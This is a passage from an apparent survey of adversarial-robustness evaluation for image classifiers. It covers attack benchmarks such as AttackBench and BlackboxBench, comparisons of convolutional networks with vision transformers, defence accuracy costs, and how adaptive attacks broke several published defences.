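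The fourth stage calculates an attack's global optimality by averaging its local optimality over all models for a dataset. The fifth ranks the attacks by global optimality, separately for each norm. When someone adds a new attack, AttackBench updates the reference from stored results without rerunning the old attacks. This update can lower the old attacks' scores. If a new attack broke the first image in the example with a change of 0.5, the old attack's local optimality would drop from 0.83 to 0.77.

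### Which attacks came closest to the reference

Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images: six for ℓ0, 21 for ℓ1 (the sum of the absolute changes to all values), 42 for ℓ2 and 33 for ℓ∞. For ImageNet, they used 5,000 validation images and left out some implementations that had done badly on CIFAR-10. The table shows the leading attacks and their global optimality on CIFAR-10, in per cent.

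| Norm | First on CIFAR-10 | Second on CIFAR-10 | First on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero, 98.4 | FMN, 85.3 | σ-zero |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD, 93.2 | Auto-PGD, 90.9 | Auto-PGD |
| ℓ2 | DDN, 92.9 | Auto-PGD, 92.9 | DDN |
| ℓ∞ | targeted Auto-PGD, 97.6 | Auto-PGD, 97.5 | targeted Auto-PGD |

σ-zero, FMN, PDPGD and DDN are all minimum-norm attacks. Auto-PGD competes with them even though Croce and Hein designed it for a fixed budget, so searching over budgets is a workable way to find small changes. No attack reached 100%, which means that on some images another method always did better. This supports AutoAttack's approach of combining several attacks.

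Attacks with similar optimality can differ greatly in speed. Under ℓ1 on ImageNet, Auto-PGD scored 98.0% for optimality and PDPGD 97.3%, but Auto-PGD took more than three times as long. VFGA, an ℓ0 attack that stops early, needed about 400 passes per image on CIFAR-10, compared with about 2,000 for σ-zero. However, VFGA fooled the ImageNet models on only 63.6% of images, even with no limit on the size of the change.

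Cinà and colleagues also looked for features that the leading attacks share. Nearly all of them rescale the gradient so that its length does not determine the step size, and every first-placed attack changes its step size during the run. These shared features are weaker evidence than an experiment that changes one feature at a time, because the attacks differ in many other ways. BIM, which uses a fixed step size, still came third under ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10 with 94.6%, three points behind the winner.

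### One attack, several programs

Under ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, the original code for Auto-PGD scored 90.9%, while the version in ART, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, scored about 26%. The difference was greatest on the adversarially trained network with data augmentation, where the original scored 97% and ART's version 3%.

Cinà and colleagues attribute the gap to the number of random starting points, which is five by default in ART and one in the original. AttackBench divides the 2,000 passes among ten runs with different perturbation budgets, so each run has about 200 passes, or 100 steps from a single start. With five starts, one run could take 1,000 passes, so two runs would use all 2,000. The ℓ1 search begins with a perturbation budget of 10. If the search ends after one or two runs, it never reaches the smaller budgets at which the attack might also have succeeded.

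The recorded pass counts only partly fit this explanation. ART's version averaged 354 backward passes per image, compared with 755 for the original, so it took fewer than half as many gradient steps. But it also made fewer passes in total, 1,176 compared with 1,530, so at least some of its runs ended before they reached the limit. Restarts may therefore not be the only cause.

Extra starting points normally make an attack stronger when it has enough time. ART's low score therefore shows that its default settings work badly with AttackBench's search and limit on passes. ART's Auto-PGD might still do well at a single budget chosen by the user.

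A reimplementation of an attack can score higher than the original code. On ImageNet, the original Auto-PGD scored 36.2% under ℓ2 and 39.1% under ℓ∞, while the version in the AdvLib library scored 95.9% and 97%. Cinà and colleagues note that the original used the cross-entropy loss and AdvLib's version used the difference of logits ratio. The loss probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since the original code scored 97.5% under ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10.

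Certain versions of FAB and the Carlini–Wagner attack use two backward passes to find the gradient of the difference between two logits, because they compute the two gradients separately. Subtracting the logits first would take only one backward pass and leave more steps within the limit. Some programs also crash. The original code for another attack, BB, crashes unless every image in the batch is already misclassified after its initial step, and the ℓ0 version of FMN in the Foolbox library can crash during projection.

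Two versions of the same attack can find similarly small changes, yet one can be much slower. On one of the CIFAR-10 networks, the original targeted Auto-PGD had a local optimality of 99.5% under ℓ∞ and AdvLib's version had 99.4%, but the original took almost four times as long.

Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) revisit these results in *Evaluating the Evaluators* without adding experiments. They argue that an attack with hidden faults can make an unsafe model look robust, which matters more now that the European AI Act requires robustness from high-risk systems. They advise checking an attack's code before relying on it. They also make a small error by crediting AdvLib with the 90.9% score for Auto-PGD. In the earlier paper, that score belongs to the original code, and AdvLib's scores on the five models average about 81%.

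### What optimality leaves uncertain

The reference curve comes from the attacks that Cinà and colleagues tested, each limited to 2,000 passes, so at every perturbation budget it is only an upper bound on the model's true robust accuracy. If all the attacks miss the same adversarial examples, they can all score close to 100%.

This is a particular risk for the k-winners-take-all network, because AttackBench includes only attacks that use gradients. Croce and Hein found that the gradient-free Square Attack was stronger against this defence than any of AutoAttack's gradient-based components. AdvLib's Auto-PGD has a local optimality of 95.8% on AttackBench's k-winners-take-all network under ℓ∞, but adding Square Attack could lower that score considerably. Cinà and colleagues plan to include gradient-free attacks.

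Each of the five CIFAR-10 models accounts for a fifth of the global score. Under ℓ∞, the original FAB scored 95.4% on the certified network and 98.1% on the one trained to resist unseen attacks, but only 0.8% on k-winners-take-all. That one low score lowers its global optimality by almost 20 points. A researcher who wants to test an ordinary adversarially trained model might still find FAB useful, and would learn more from its local scores than from its rank.

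Some of the published local scores also do not fit the formula. Against the undefended CIFAR-10 network under ℓ2, the TorchAttacks library's version of Auto-PGD made one forward pass per image and no backward passes. Its success rate was 5.2%, the share of images this network misclassifies without any attack. The attack found no adversarial perturbations and should have scored zero, but its listed local optimality is 66.2%. This problem probably affects the leading attacks less than those near the bottom of the ranking, because the leading attacks succeed on nearly every image.

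### Budgets for black-box and transfer attacks

A limit on forward and backward passes suits white-box attacks, but black-box attackers are usually limited by the number of queries they can make to the target model. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) compared 29 attacks that query the target and 30 transfer attacks, which build their altered images on a substitute model. It allowed 10,000 queries per image for untargeted attacks and 100,000 for targeted ones, because most targeted attacks would never have fooled the model with 10,000. The main comparison limited changes to each image to 0.03 in ℓ∞ (slightly less than 8/255) or 3 in ℓ2. For each query attack, the paper reports the success rate and the mean and median number of queries.

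The query limit does not cover all the resources an attacker uses. MCG, the best attack in *BlackboxBench* among those that use the target's scores, also uses a substitute model. Neither the substitute nor the computation used on it counts towards the limit. MCG's lead is good evidence that a substitute helps, but it does not show that MCG searches better than an attack without one.

The perturbation budget also affects how well a benchmark can distinguish between attacks. With a limit of 1/255, none of the score-based attacks that Zheng and colleagues tested on an undefended ResNet-50 succeeded on more than 31% of the images. At 32/255, NES succeeded on 79% and all the others on 100%, so the others could no longer be ranked by success rate.

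Transfer attacks do not query the target, so their computing budget is the number of steps they take on the substitute model. Most of those in *BlackboxBench* stopped improving after about 50 steps. Several attacks that use momentum did best with ten steps, probably because more steps built up too much momentum. Changing the step size or periodically resetting the momentum largely solved the problem. Giving every attack 50 steps would therefore not be entirely fair, since it would penalise the momentum attacks for a setting that their users could easily change.

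Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, ran untargeted attacks for ten steps and targeted ones for 300, with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. That budget is about twice the one in *BlackboxBench*, so their success rates are not comparable. They created the altered images on a ResNet-50 and tested them on that network and twelve other models, five of which had defences. The results show that a strong white-box attack can transfer poorly. BIM fooled the ResNet-50 on 99.6% of images but averaged only 27.7% over all 13 models, less than the 30.3% average for the one-step FGSM.

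The comparison also casts doubt on some claims of progress. A 2018 version of BIM with momentum averaged 38.3%, while three of the more recent methods averaged between 31.4% and 36.3%. Wang and colleagues suspect that some earlier studies had not compared their methods fairly with the established ones.

Some attacks build altered images on several substitute models and then refine them with a few queries to the target. *TransferBench* (Brau et al., 2025) tested such attacks in 16 scenarios with the same query budgets throughout. Earlier evaluations had covered only conditions that favoured the attacker, so the scenarios vary how similar the substitute models are to one another and whether the target has a defence. Refining the images with queries brought little or no benefit over attacks that did not use queries for refinement, contrary to what earlier papers had claimed.

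## How can an architecture be compared apart from its training?

Attack benchmarks treat each model as a fixed target, so the reason one model resists better than another is irrelevant to the comparison. Someone choosing a network design needs to know that reason, because some of the resistance comes from the design and some from the training. A defence leaderboard cannot separate the two. In 2020 the RobustBench website, *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, listed several defended versions of one design, WideResNet-28-10, whose robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 ranged from 0.00% to 62.76%.

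Most research on architecture compares convolutional networks with vision transformers. A convolutional network, such as a ResNet or WideResNet, applies the same small filters at every position in the image. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and uses attention, which lets each patch draw on information from the others. Early studies reached different conclusions about which family is more robust, and later studies attributed the disagreement to differences in how the networks had been trained and tested.

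### Two uses of an undefended model

An undefended model can serve as the reference for a defence. An ordinarily trained WideResNet-28-10 has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy at 8/255. The same network defended by feature scattering, a form of adversarial training, has 89.98% clean accuracy and 36.64% robust accuracy. Neither model used extra data, so the defence raised robust accuracy by 36.64 points and lowered clean accuracy by 4.80 points.

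Researchers may also want to rank undefended networks to see which design is more robust. The usual score cannot do this because the test is so hard that every undefended network scores close to zero, which is known as a floor effect. *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) reports that an undefended ResNet-50 and an undefended transformer, DeiT-S, both scored 0% on ImageNet under AutoAttack at 4/255.

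A smaller budget lifts the scores off the floor. At a budget of 0.001, the ResNet-50 kept 17.8% and DeiT-S 22.1%. However, 0.001 is about a quarter of one pixel level, so saving the altered picture as an ordinary image file would erase most of the change. The order of two networks can also depend on which small budget the tester picks. Suppose two undefended networks classify the same five images correctly, and an attack finds these smallest successful changes, in pixel levels:

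| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Network B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

At a budget of 0.3 levels, A keeps 100% accuracy and B 60%. At one level, A has 0% and B 40%. At the standard eight levels, both have 0%. The median smallest change doesn't require choosing a budget and puts A slightly ahead, but it doesn't reflect how much change B's two hardest images can withstand. A curve of accuracy against budget shows all of this, but gives no single ranking when two curves cross.

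The other remedy is to train every design adversarially with one recipe and compare the results at the standard budget. This measures how well a design responds to adversarial training, which is different from its robustness after ordinary training. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* measured both on ImageNet, and the designs ranked differently on each. After ordinary training, the original vision transformer, ViT, withstood larger changes to the image best, while the accuracy of Swin, a later transformer, dropped quickly. After adversarial training, Swin-B had 57.3% robust accuracy at 4/255, while ViT-B, a network of almost the same size, had 49.7%.

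### Matching one transformer with one convolutional network

Bai and colleagues objected that earlier studies had compared ResNet-50, which has about 25 million adjustable weights, with ViT-B, which has about 86 million. The networks had also differed in training data, training length and augmentation (random changes to the training images). Bai's team chose DeiT-S because its size, about 22 million weights, is close to that of ResNet-50. They trained both networks on ImageNet for 100 passes through the data. Clean accuracy was almost the same, at 76.9% for ResNet-50 and 76.8% for DeiT-S.

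They then trained both adversarially at 4/255, with a single attack step per image to save computation, and found that no one recipe suited both. DeiT-S normally needs strong augmentation, but adding adversarial changes on top made the images too hard to learn from. It kept only about 4% accuracy against five steps of PGD. Introducing the augmentation gradually over the first ten passes raised this to about 44%. With ResNet-50's recipe, DeiT-S trained stably but lost 6.6 points of clean accuracy and 8.4 points against 100 steps of PGD. In the other direction, ResNet-50's training collapsed with AdamW, the optimiser used for DeiT-S, and became unstable with the strong augmentation. (An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights.)

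One change, to the activation function, did carry over. ResNet-50 uses ReLUs, whose slope jumps from zero to one, while DeiT-S uses GELU, a smooth function of similar shape. Earlier research had suggested that the jump weakens adversarial training, so Bai and colleagues replaced ResNet-50's ReLUs with GELU. The table gives accuracy in per cent at 4/255.

| Network | Activation | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
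|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.77 | 32.26 | 26.41 |
| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.38 | 40.27 | 35.51 |
| DeiT-S | GELU | 66.50 | 40.32 | 35.50 |

Bai and colleagues count GELU as part of the transformer's training recipe, but it is a component of the network. The experiment therefore shows that one small component can account for a nine-point gap, without any switch from convolution to attention. It does not show that convolutional networks and transformers are equally robust in general, because it compares only one pair of networks, and they were still trained with different optimisers and augmentation.

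Their test with visible patches gives clearer evidence about the effect of training. The attack pastes up to four textured patches onto an image, covering at most 10% of it. Without adversarial training, DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy and ResNet-50 only 19.7%. This 28-point gap came from the augmentation, because ResNet-50 reached 48.6% when the researchers trained it with the same three augmentation methods as DeiT-S. One of these methods, CutMix, which pastes a piece of one training image over another, alone raised ResNet-50 to 49.1%.

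### One recipe for many designs

*Robust ART* (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2021) presents RobustART, a benchmark of 49 published designs, all trained in the ordinary way on ImageNet with the same augmentation and the same number of passes through the data. Tang's team ran nine kinds of attack at three budgets each, which for ℓ∞ were 0.5/255, 2/255 and 8/255. In the worst case over the attacks, the three most robust families were the transformers ViT, ViTAE and DeiT.

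Design also affected robustness within the convolutional family. WideResNet-101-2 and RepVGG-B3 have nearly the same size and clean accuracy, but scored 36.6% and 23.7% under PGD at 0.5/255.

These scores are the share of attacks that failed, not robust accuracies in the usual sense. They are apparently calculated only over images that the model first classified correctly, since one model scores 75.8% with a clean accuracy of 74.7%. Low clean accuracy therefore does not reduce a model's score. This favours the transformers, because the shared recipe left out the strong augmentation they normally need. ViT-B/16 reached 66.7% clean accuracy with this recipe, compared with 76.3% for ResNet-50. With a recipe designed for transformers, ViT-B/16's clean accuracy rose to 75.1%, and its worst-case score at 0.5/255 fell from 22.3% to 18.7%.

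The training recipes also differed. Tang and colleagues trained convolutional networks with the optimiser SGD and used the newer AdamW for transformers, which fail to train with SGD. In a separate test, switching from SGD to AdamW usually lowered the robustness of ordinary convolutional networks, but it raised the small MobileNetV3's score under PGD from 11.4% to 21.6%.

Several of the same researchers removed this difference in a later experiment. In *Exploring the Relationship between Architectural Design and Adversarially Robust Generalization*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022) adversarially trained 20 designs on CIFAR-10, all with AdamW, the same augmentation and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. They then attacked the networks under three norms. The table gives the accuracy of six networks in per cent, with AutoAttack for ℓ∞ and PGD for the other two norms. The last column is the per-image worst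 case.

| Network | Family | Clean | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 1.5 | ℓ1, 40 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | convolutional | 87.92 | 45.40 | 17.52 | 15.90 | 14.32 |
| WideResNet | convolutional | 89.54 | 44.13 | 22.55 | 23.68 | 20.88 |
| VGG | convolutional | 84.30 | 41.66 | 26.78 | 31.48 | 25.32 |
| ViT | transformer | 78.76 | 38.00 | 30.86 | 39.27 | 29.24 |
| PVTv2 | transformer | 75.99 | 38.18 | 35.77 | 46.14 | 33.54 |
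| CvT | transformer | 73.76 | 33.67 | 12.75 | 9.25 | 8.76 |

The convolutional networks did better under ℓ∞, the norm used in training, and most transformers did better under ℓ2 and ℓ1. Liu and colleagues conjecture that convolutional networks overfit to the kind of attack they trained on. The ranking under ℓ2 and ℓ1 may depend on the chosen budgets, and the ℓ2 budget of 1.5 is three times the one on RobustBench. The networks also ranged in size from fewer than one million weights to 56 million, because matching the sizes made training collapse. A network's family also doesn't reliably predict how robust it will be. CvT, a transformer, came last of the 20 networks in the worst case, and VGG, a convolutional design from 2014, finished just ahead of Swin, another transformer.

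Liu and colleagues offer an explanation from learning theory. Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of functions can fit random labels, and lower complexity implies a smaller gap between training and test results. For a linear classifier with two classes, the complexity under attack exceeds the ordinary complexity by at most

εΘ · d^(1 − 1/p) / √n,

where n is the number of training images, d is the number of input values, and Θ is the largest size allowed for the weights in the ℓp norm. With p = 2, the expression contains √d, which is about 55 for CIFAR-10. With p = 1, this factor disappears. For weights of similar size nothing is gained, because their ℓ1 norm is itself √d times their ℓ2 norm. The bound becomes tighter only if most weights are close to zero. PVTv2 and CoAtNet, the two designs with the best worst-case accuracy, did have the highest share of such weights. This fits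 the explanation but doesn't establish it, since the theorem covers linear classifiers and the networks are deep.

### Modern designs from both families

*A Comprehensive Study* (2023) extended the comparison to newer networks. It covers 55 ImageNet models that differ in design and in how they were trained, including by ordinary training, pre-training on a larger dataset and adversarial training. The adversarially trained models include ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows several features from transformers, such as cutting the image into patches at the start and using fewer activation and normalisation layers. The table gives results at 4/255 for networks that the study's own team trained.

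| Network | Family | Weights, millions | Clean, % | AutoAttack, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | convolutional | 57 | 72.4 | 46.7 |
| ConvNeXt-S | convolutional | 48 | 77.3 | 54.3 |
| ConvNeXt-B | convolutional | 84 | 77.2 | 56.8 |
| ConvNeXt-L | convolutional | 189 | 78.8 | 60.1 |
| ViT-B | transformer | 83 | 74.7 | 49.7 |
| Swin-S | transformer | 47 | 76.6 | 55.6 |
| Swin-B | transformer | 84 | 76.6 | 57.3 |
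| Swin-L | transformer | 187 | 79.7 | 62.3 |

Swin leads ConvNeXt at every size, but only by 0.5 to 2.2 points, or 5 to 22 of the 1,000 test images. The differences within each family are larger. ViT-B is 7.6 points behind Swin-B, and ResNet-152 is 7.6 points behind the smaller ConvNeXt-S.

*A Comprehensive Study* attributes the success of both modern designs to the features they share. That is plausible, but the experiment did not add these features to a network one at a time. Training could explain part of ResNet-152's deficit, because some of the newer training methods do not suit ResNets. On Swin-S, a combination of these methods (augmentation, softened labels and averaged weights) raised robust accuracy from 48.7% to 55.6%. That gain of 6.9 points is about three times the largest gap between ConvNeXt and Swin.

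### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the perturbation budget. *A Comprehensive Study* uses this to explain why RobustART found transformers more robust while an earlier study by Mahmood, Mahmood and van Dijk found no advantage. RobustART's results support this explanation. Under PGD, DeiT is more robust than ResNeXt, a convolutional network, at 0.5/255 but less robust at 2/255. The budget used in training has a similar effect. A ResNet-152 trained at 16/255 had 41.0% robust accuracy at 4/255, compared with 46.7% for one trained at 4/255, but the network trained at 16/255 did better at 8/255. The two networks also differ slightly in design, so the training budget may not be the only cause.

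The choice of attack can also change which architecture appears more robust. Tang and colleagues found ViT more robust than ResNet under AutoAttack but less robust under the one-step FGSM. AutoAttack is the stronger test, so its result is better evidence.

An attack can also work better against one family than the other. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2022) notes that convolutional networks rely more on fine detail and transformers more on coarse structure. Common attacks change mainly fine detail, which could make transformers look more robust. The paper therefore introduces an attack that can alter an image's Fourier transform, which describes the image as a sum of waves. The attack changes either the strength of the waves or their position (phase), while keeping the overall change to the image small.

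Changing pixels directly was the most effective attack on the two ResNets, and changing the phase was the most effective on the ViTs and Swin-B. At high attack success rates, the transformers were at least as robust as the ResNets to the pixel attack but less robust to both wave attacks. The order changed again at the smallest changes to the image.

These were ready-made models, and most of the transformers had been trained on a larger dataset, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of architecture. Training again seems to have had an effect on DeiT-S, which learnt partly by imitating a convolutional network and behaved more like a ResNet than the other transformers did. A version trained without this imitation was more vulnerable to the phase attack, as the other transformers were.

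### A 2025 comparison with synthetic training data

WideResNets long held the top places for CIFAR-10, where transformers tend to overfit because the dataset is small. In a 2025 conference paper, *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues argued that enough synthetic data overcomes this disadvantage. They used TRADES to train transformers on a mixture of real images and 50 million generated ones, and compared them with published results for WideResNet-70-16. All three networks below were trained for 2,000 passes through the data, with the same number of generated images and the same batch size. Accuracies are in per cent, and AutoAttack was run at 8/255.

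| Network | Weights, millions | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 | 93.25 | 70.69 |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 | 94.35 | 71.31 |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 | 94.75 | 72.17 |

The smaller transformer outperforms the WideResNet by 0.62 points with a third of the weights. The larger transformer, which is closer to the WideResNet in size, outperforms it by 1.48 points. Wu and colleagues also report 74.97% for ViT-L/2, but they trained it for 10,000 passes, so it can't be compared fairly with a WideResNet trained for 2,000.

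Some differences in training remain even at 2,000 passes. The transformers used an optimiser called Lion and the WideResNet used SGD. To check whether Lion explained the lead, Wu's team trained a smaller WideResNet with it. It reached 67.42%, against a published 67.31% for the same design with SGD, so Lion probably was not the main cause. They also tuned two other settings for the transformers: the weight that TRADES gives to robustness and the amount of label smoothing, which softens the correct answers used in training. ViT-B/2 scored 71.07% with the values they used for WideResNets, which reduces its lead to 0.38 points. The evidence for an advantage is therefore stronger for ViT-L/2 than for ViT-B/2, although each figure seems to come from a single training run.

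### What a defence costs in clean accuracy

Bunzel used undefended models as a reference for defences instead of ranking them. VanillaBench, released in July 2026, covers 186 defended models from four RobustBench leaderboards. It involves no new training or attacks. For each defended model with clean accuracy a, it calculates

Δ = a − r,

where r is the published accuracy of an undefended model. A negative result means that the defended model is less accurate on unaltered images.

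The gap in clean accuracy between a defended model and an undefended one depends on which undefended model is the reference. One option is the best undefended model known for each dataset, with an accuracy of 99.50% on CIFAR-10, 96.08% on CIFAR-100 and 91.00% on ImageNet. This comparison is useful to a buyer who could choose any model, but it combines the accuracy lost to the defence with differences in design. Bunzel therefore also compared each defended model with an ordinarily trained network of the same architecture. The table gives the mean loss of clean accuracy in percentage points.

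| Leaderboard | Defended models | Loss against best model | Loss against matched architecture | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 98 | 12.01 | 7.59 | 7.92 (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 20 | 7.71 | 3.50 | 4.04 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 38 | 29.47 | 17.47 | 13.96 (10 models) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 30 | 17.88 | 8.52 | 8.52 (30 models) |

Some of the paper's figure captions contradict its tables. According to one caption, every defended CIFAR-10 model has a clean accuracy of 64% or less, but the mean in the tables is 87.49%.

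Bunzel found a match for 184 of the 186 models, but 94 of the matches are proxies, which are related networks used because nobody had published an ordinary accuracy for the exact network. For example, the proxy for WideResNet-70-16, a popular design for defences, is the smaller WideResNet-40-8. The proxies make little difference to the mean loss on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 they account for 28 of the 38 matches and raise it by 3.5 points.

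The CIFAR-100 proxies seem to contain an error. VanillaBench reports that the most robust CIFAR-100 model, a WideResNet-70-16 with 75.13% clean accuracy, is 20.21 points below its proxy. The proxy's accuracy must be 95.34%, which is the figure given for WideResNet-40-8 on CIFAR-10. That is implausible for CIFAR-100, where the best undefended model of any design has 96.08% and the similar WideResNet-28-10 has 80.75%. The loss would be only 5.6 points if measured against WideResNet-28-10. The mean loss of 17.47 points is therefore probably too high, and the exact-match figure of 13.96 is more reliable, although it rests on only ten models.

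More robust models do not necessarily lose more clean accuracy. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models under ℓ∞ attacks average 5.85 points lower in clean accuracy than the best undefended model, less than half the mean loss for the whole leaderboard. This comparison does not disprove a trade-off within a single network, because the models on the leaderboard also differ in size, data and training.

Even when a defended and an undefended model have exactly the same architecture, their training can differ. About a quarter of the defended CIFAR-10 models under ℓ∞ used extra training data, which may hide some of the accuracy lost to the defence. For many ImageNet networks, the undefended model's reference accuracy comes from an older training recipe. Better recipes exist for the same designs, and using them would raise the reference accuracy and widen the gap between the two models. Bunzel suggests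 evaluating defended and undefended models under one protocol, and training undefended versions of the designs that lack a published accuracy.

Tang and colleagues' results for ViT-B/16 suggest that a defence's apparent effect on clean accuracy can depend heavily on the reference it is compared with. With the plain recipe, training on equal numbers of clean and adversarial images raised clean accuracy from 66.7% to 70.0%. With the recipe designed for transformers, it lowered clean accuracy from 75.1% to 74.7%, even though the perturbation budget used in training was only 0.5/255 instead of 16/255.

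## How is an adaptive attack built, and can the work be automated?

Comparisons between defences or architectures are fair only if the attack works about equally well on every model. AutoAttack does this on most adversarially trained networks but can fail on unusual defences, which need an adaptive attack built for the particular defence. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* explains why running even the best existing attacks with their default settings is not enough. Researchers tuned those attacks on earlier defences, so there is a good chance that they will do badly on a new one.

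The attacker in such a test knows how the defence works, but the defence may keep a small secret, such as random numbers drawn afresh for each image. The guidelines accept a secret only if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker cannot work it out by querying the model. Adding one fixed secret vector to every output would fail the second condition, because the attacker could find the vector by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. The attacker must also stay within the threat model that the defence claims to withstand.

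### Signs that an attack has failed

Tramèr and colleagues checked the papers behind the 13 defences they attacked for warning signs like those Athalye and colleagues had listed. One such sign is a model that still classifies some images correctly when the attack can change them without limit. The table shows five cases in which an odd result pointed to a fault in the original test.

| Defence | Odd result in the original paper | Fault in the attack |
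|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting codes | nearly 40% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 | rounding spoiled the gradient |
| ADP | BIM often beat PGD, which differs only in its random start | too few steps, and steps too small |
| Temporal dependency | an attack with no limit on the change sometimes failed | probably a coding error |
| Mixup inference | on one model, the adapted attack did little better than one that ignored the defence | it averaged finished perturbations instead of gradients |
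| Turning a weakness into a strength | two similar losses succeeded 8.5% and 32% of the time | steps followed the raw gradient instead of its sign |

The error-correcting defence trains many networks, each on a different yes-or-no question, and picks the class whose code of zeros and ones best matches their answers. Its inventors concluded that the gradients were sound because accuracy fell quickly as the attacker's budget grew. Tramèr's team noticed that accuracy never reached zero, although a budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn any image grey. The defence's program passed the scores through exponentials and logarithms. With exact arithmetic, log(exp(−200)) is −200, but a computer using 32-bit numbers rounds exp(−200) to zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

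Removing the unnecessary functions and using Carlini and Wagner's loss cut accuracy from the claimed 57% to below 20%, at a budget of 0.031. Tramèr's team then targeted each of the nine wrong classes in turn, with five starts per class, and counted the attack as successful if any step of the search produced a misclassification. These changes cut accuracy to below 5%.

The original evaluation of ADP, the ensemble trained for diverse predictions, had a simpler problem. ADP's inventors attacked it with ten steps of ε/10, which can move a value by at most ε, but crossing the whole allowed range takes 2ε. The next table shows the results at a budget of 0.01 as Tramèr and colleagues strengthened the attack one change at a time.

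| Attack on ADP | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| original test | 48 |
| steps three times as large | 26 |
| 50 steps | 20 |
| 250 steps | 10 |
| three runs of 250 steps | 7 |
| Brendel & Bethge attack on the surviving images | 5 |
| the same attack, repeated a few times | 0 |

Running PGD for more than 250 steps made no difference, so someone who used only PGD might have concluded that the model had some real robustness. The Brendel & Bethge attack succeeded because it searches differently. It starts from a heavily altered image that the model already misclassifies, then follows the boundary between right and wrong answers back towards the original image. The original paper had used many attacks, but BIM, PGD and a third method were so similar that when one failed, the others were likely to fail too.

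The temporal-dependency defence protects speech recognition by transcribing part of a recording and checking whether the result matches the start of the full transcript. Its inventors' own adaptive attack had almost the right objective, but it sometimes failed even without a limit on the added noise. An unlimited attack should always succeed, because enough noise drowns out any recording. The version built by Tramèr and colleagues always succeeded, with a median change of 46 on a scale of 65,536, compared with 41 for an undefended system. The original attack code was not public, so Tramèr and colleagues could not confirm what had gone wrong.

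### From reading a paper to breaking a defence

Tramèr and colleagues began each evaluation by reading the defence's paper and source code to find reasons the original test might have been too weak. They tried the simplest attack that could confirm or rule out each reason, and added complexity only when it failed. Every technique they needed was already well known. The inventors of all but one defence accepted the result, and the inventors of the other did not reply.

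The team deliberately chose a small, varied sample of defences, each of which had appeared at one of three leading machine-learning conferences and illustrated a different idea. The 13 successes are therefore strong evidence that published tests can be inadequate, but they do not show what share of all defences would fail. The team reported every defence it selected, so it was not hiding failures. At least three of the 13 papers did not explicitly analyse adaptive attacks, which was a more basic omission than those in the other papers.

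A common mistake was to attack only part of the defence. A method based on the sparse Fourier transform compresses an image, reconstructs it and passes the result to a classifier. Its inventors made adversarial examples for the classifier alone and found that compression usually removed their effect. They claimed over 75% accuracy on handwritten digits when an attacker could change 55 pixels, although other research had found that changing 25 pixels can alter how a person reads a digit. The compression step was already differentiable, so Tramèr's team ran an existing attack on the compression and classifier together. This attack needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, about the same as for an undefended model.

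A complex defence may depend mostly on one component. One generative classifier uses three networks and random sampling to give each class a score made of four terms. Tramèr's team found that only one of these terms varied much between classes. Attacking that term alone reduced accuracy to below 5% on both handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. The defence also had a detector for suspicious images, but on CIFAR-10 an easier attack got past both the classifier and the detector every time. The classifier received its input from an inner layer of another network, so the attacker could alter an image until that layer's output resembled the output for an ordinary picture of another class.

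The same idea defeated a detector called The Odds are Odd. It compares the logits of an image with those of noisy copies. If the model's answer is y, and i is another class, the detector computes

E[z(x + η)ᵢ − z(x + η)_y] + z(x)_y − z(x)ᵢ,

where η is random noise and E is the average over many noisy copies. It rejects the image if the result is too high for any i. Suppose an ordinary image gives y a lead of 12 over i, and noise reduces the lead to 11. The result is −11 + 12 = 1. PGD tends to produce very confident mistakes, with a lead of perhaps 30 that noise reduces to 20, so the result is 10. A minimum-norm attack stops just past the boundary. Its lead might be 1, and noise might turn it into a deficit of 9, which also gives 10. The detector catches both.

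An attacker who knows this can aim for logits that look normal. Tramèr and colleagues took an ordinary image x_t of another class and minimised ‖z(x′) − z(x_t)‖², the squared distance between its logits and those of the altered image x′. The detector's inventors had claimed that it caught 71.4% of attacks at 8/255. It caught 17% of the logit-matching attacks with one source of noise and 10% with ten. When the attack also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none, though it mistakenly rejects some ordinary images.

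A better objective can be simpler than the original. The Max-Mahalanobis defence assigns each class a fixed point and picks the class whose point is closest to the network's features. Its highest logit was usually near 0 and the others near −200, and cross-entropy loss works poorly with such a large gap. Dividing the logits by a constant lowered accuracy from 24% to 18%. Tramèr's team then dropped the logits and moved the features towards the point for each wrong class. Accuracy fell below 0.5% at a budget of 0.031.

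Sometimes no single loss is convenient. The defence called Turning a Weakness into a Strength accepts an image only if its prediction is stable under noise and a few attack steps can change it. Its inventors tried to satisfy both conditions with a loss made of four terms. Tramèr's team instead ran 100 steps of PGD to get a confident mistake x′, then searched along the straight line between it and the original image:

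x_α = αx′ + (1 − α)x.

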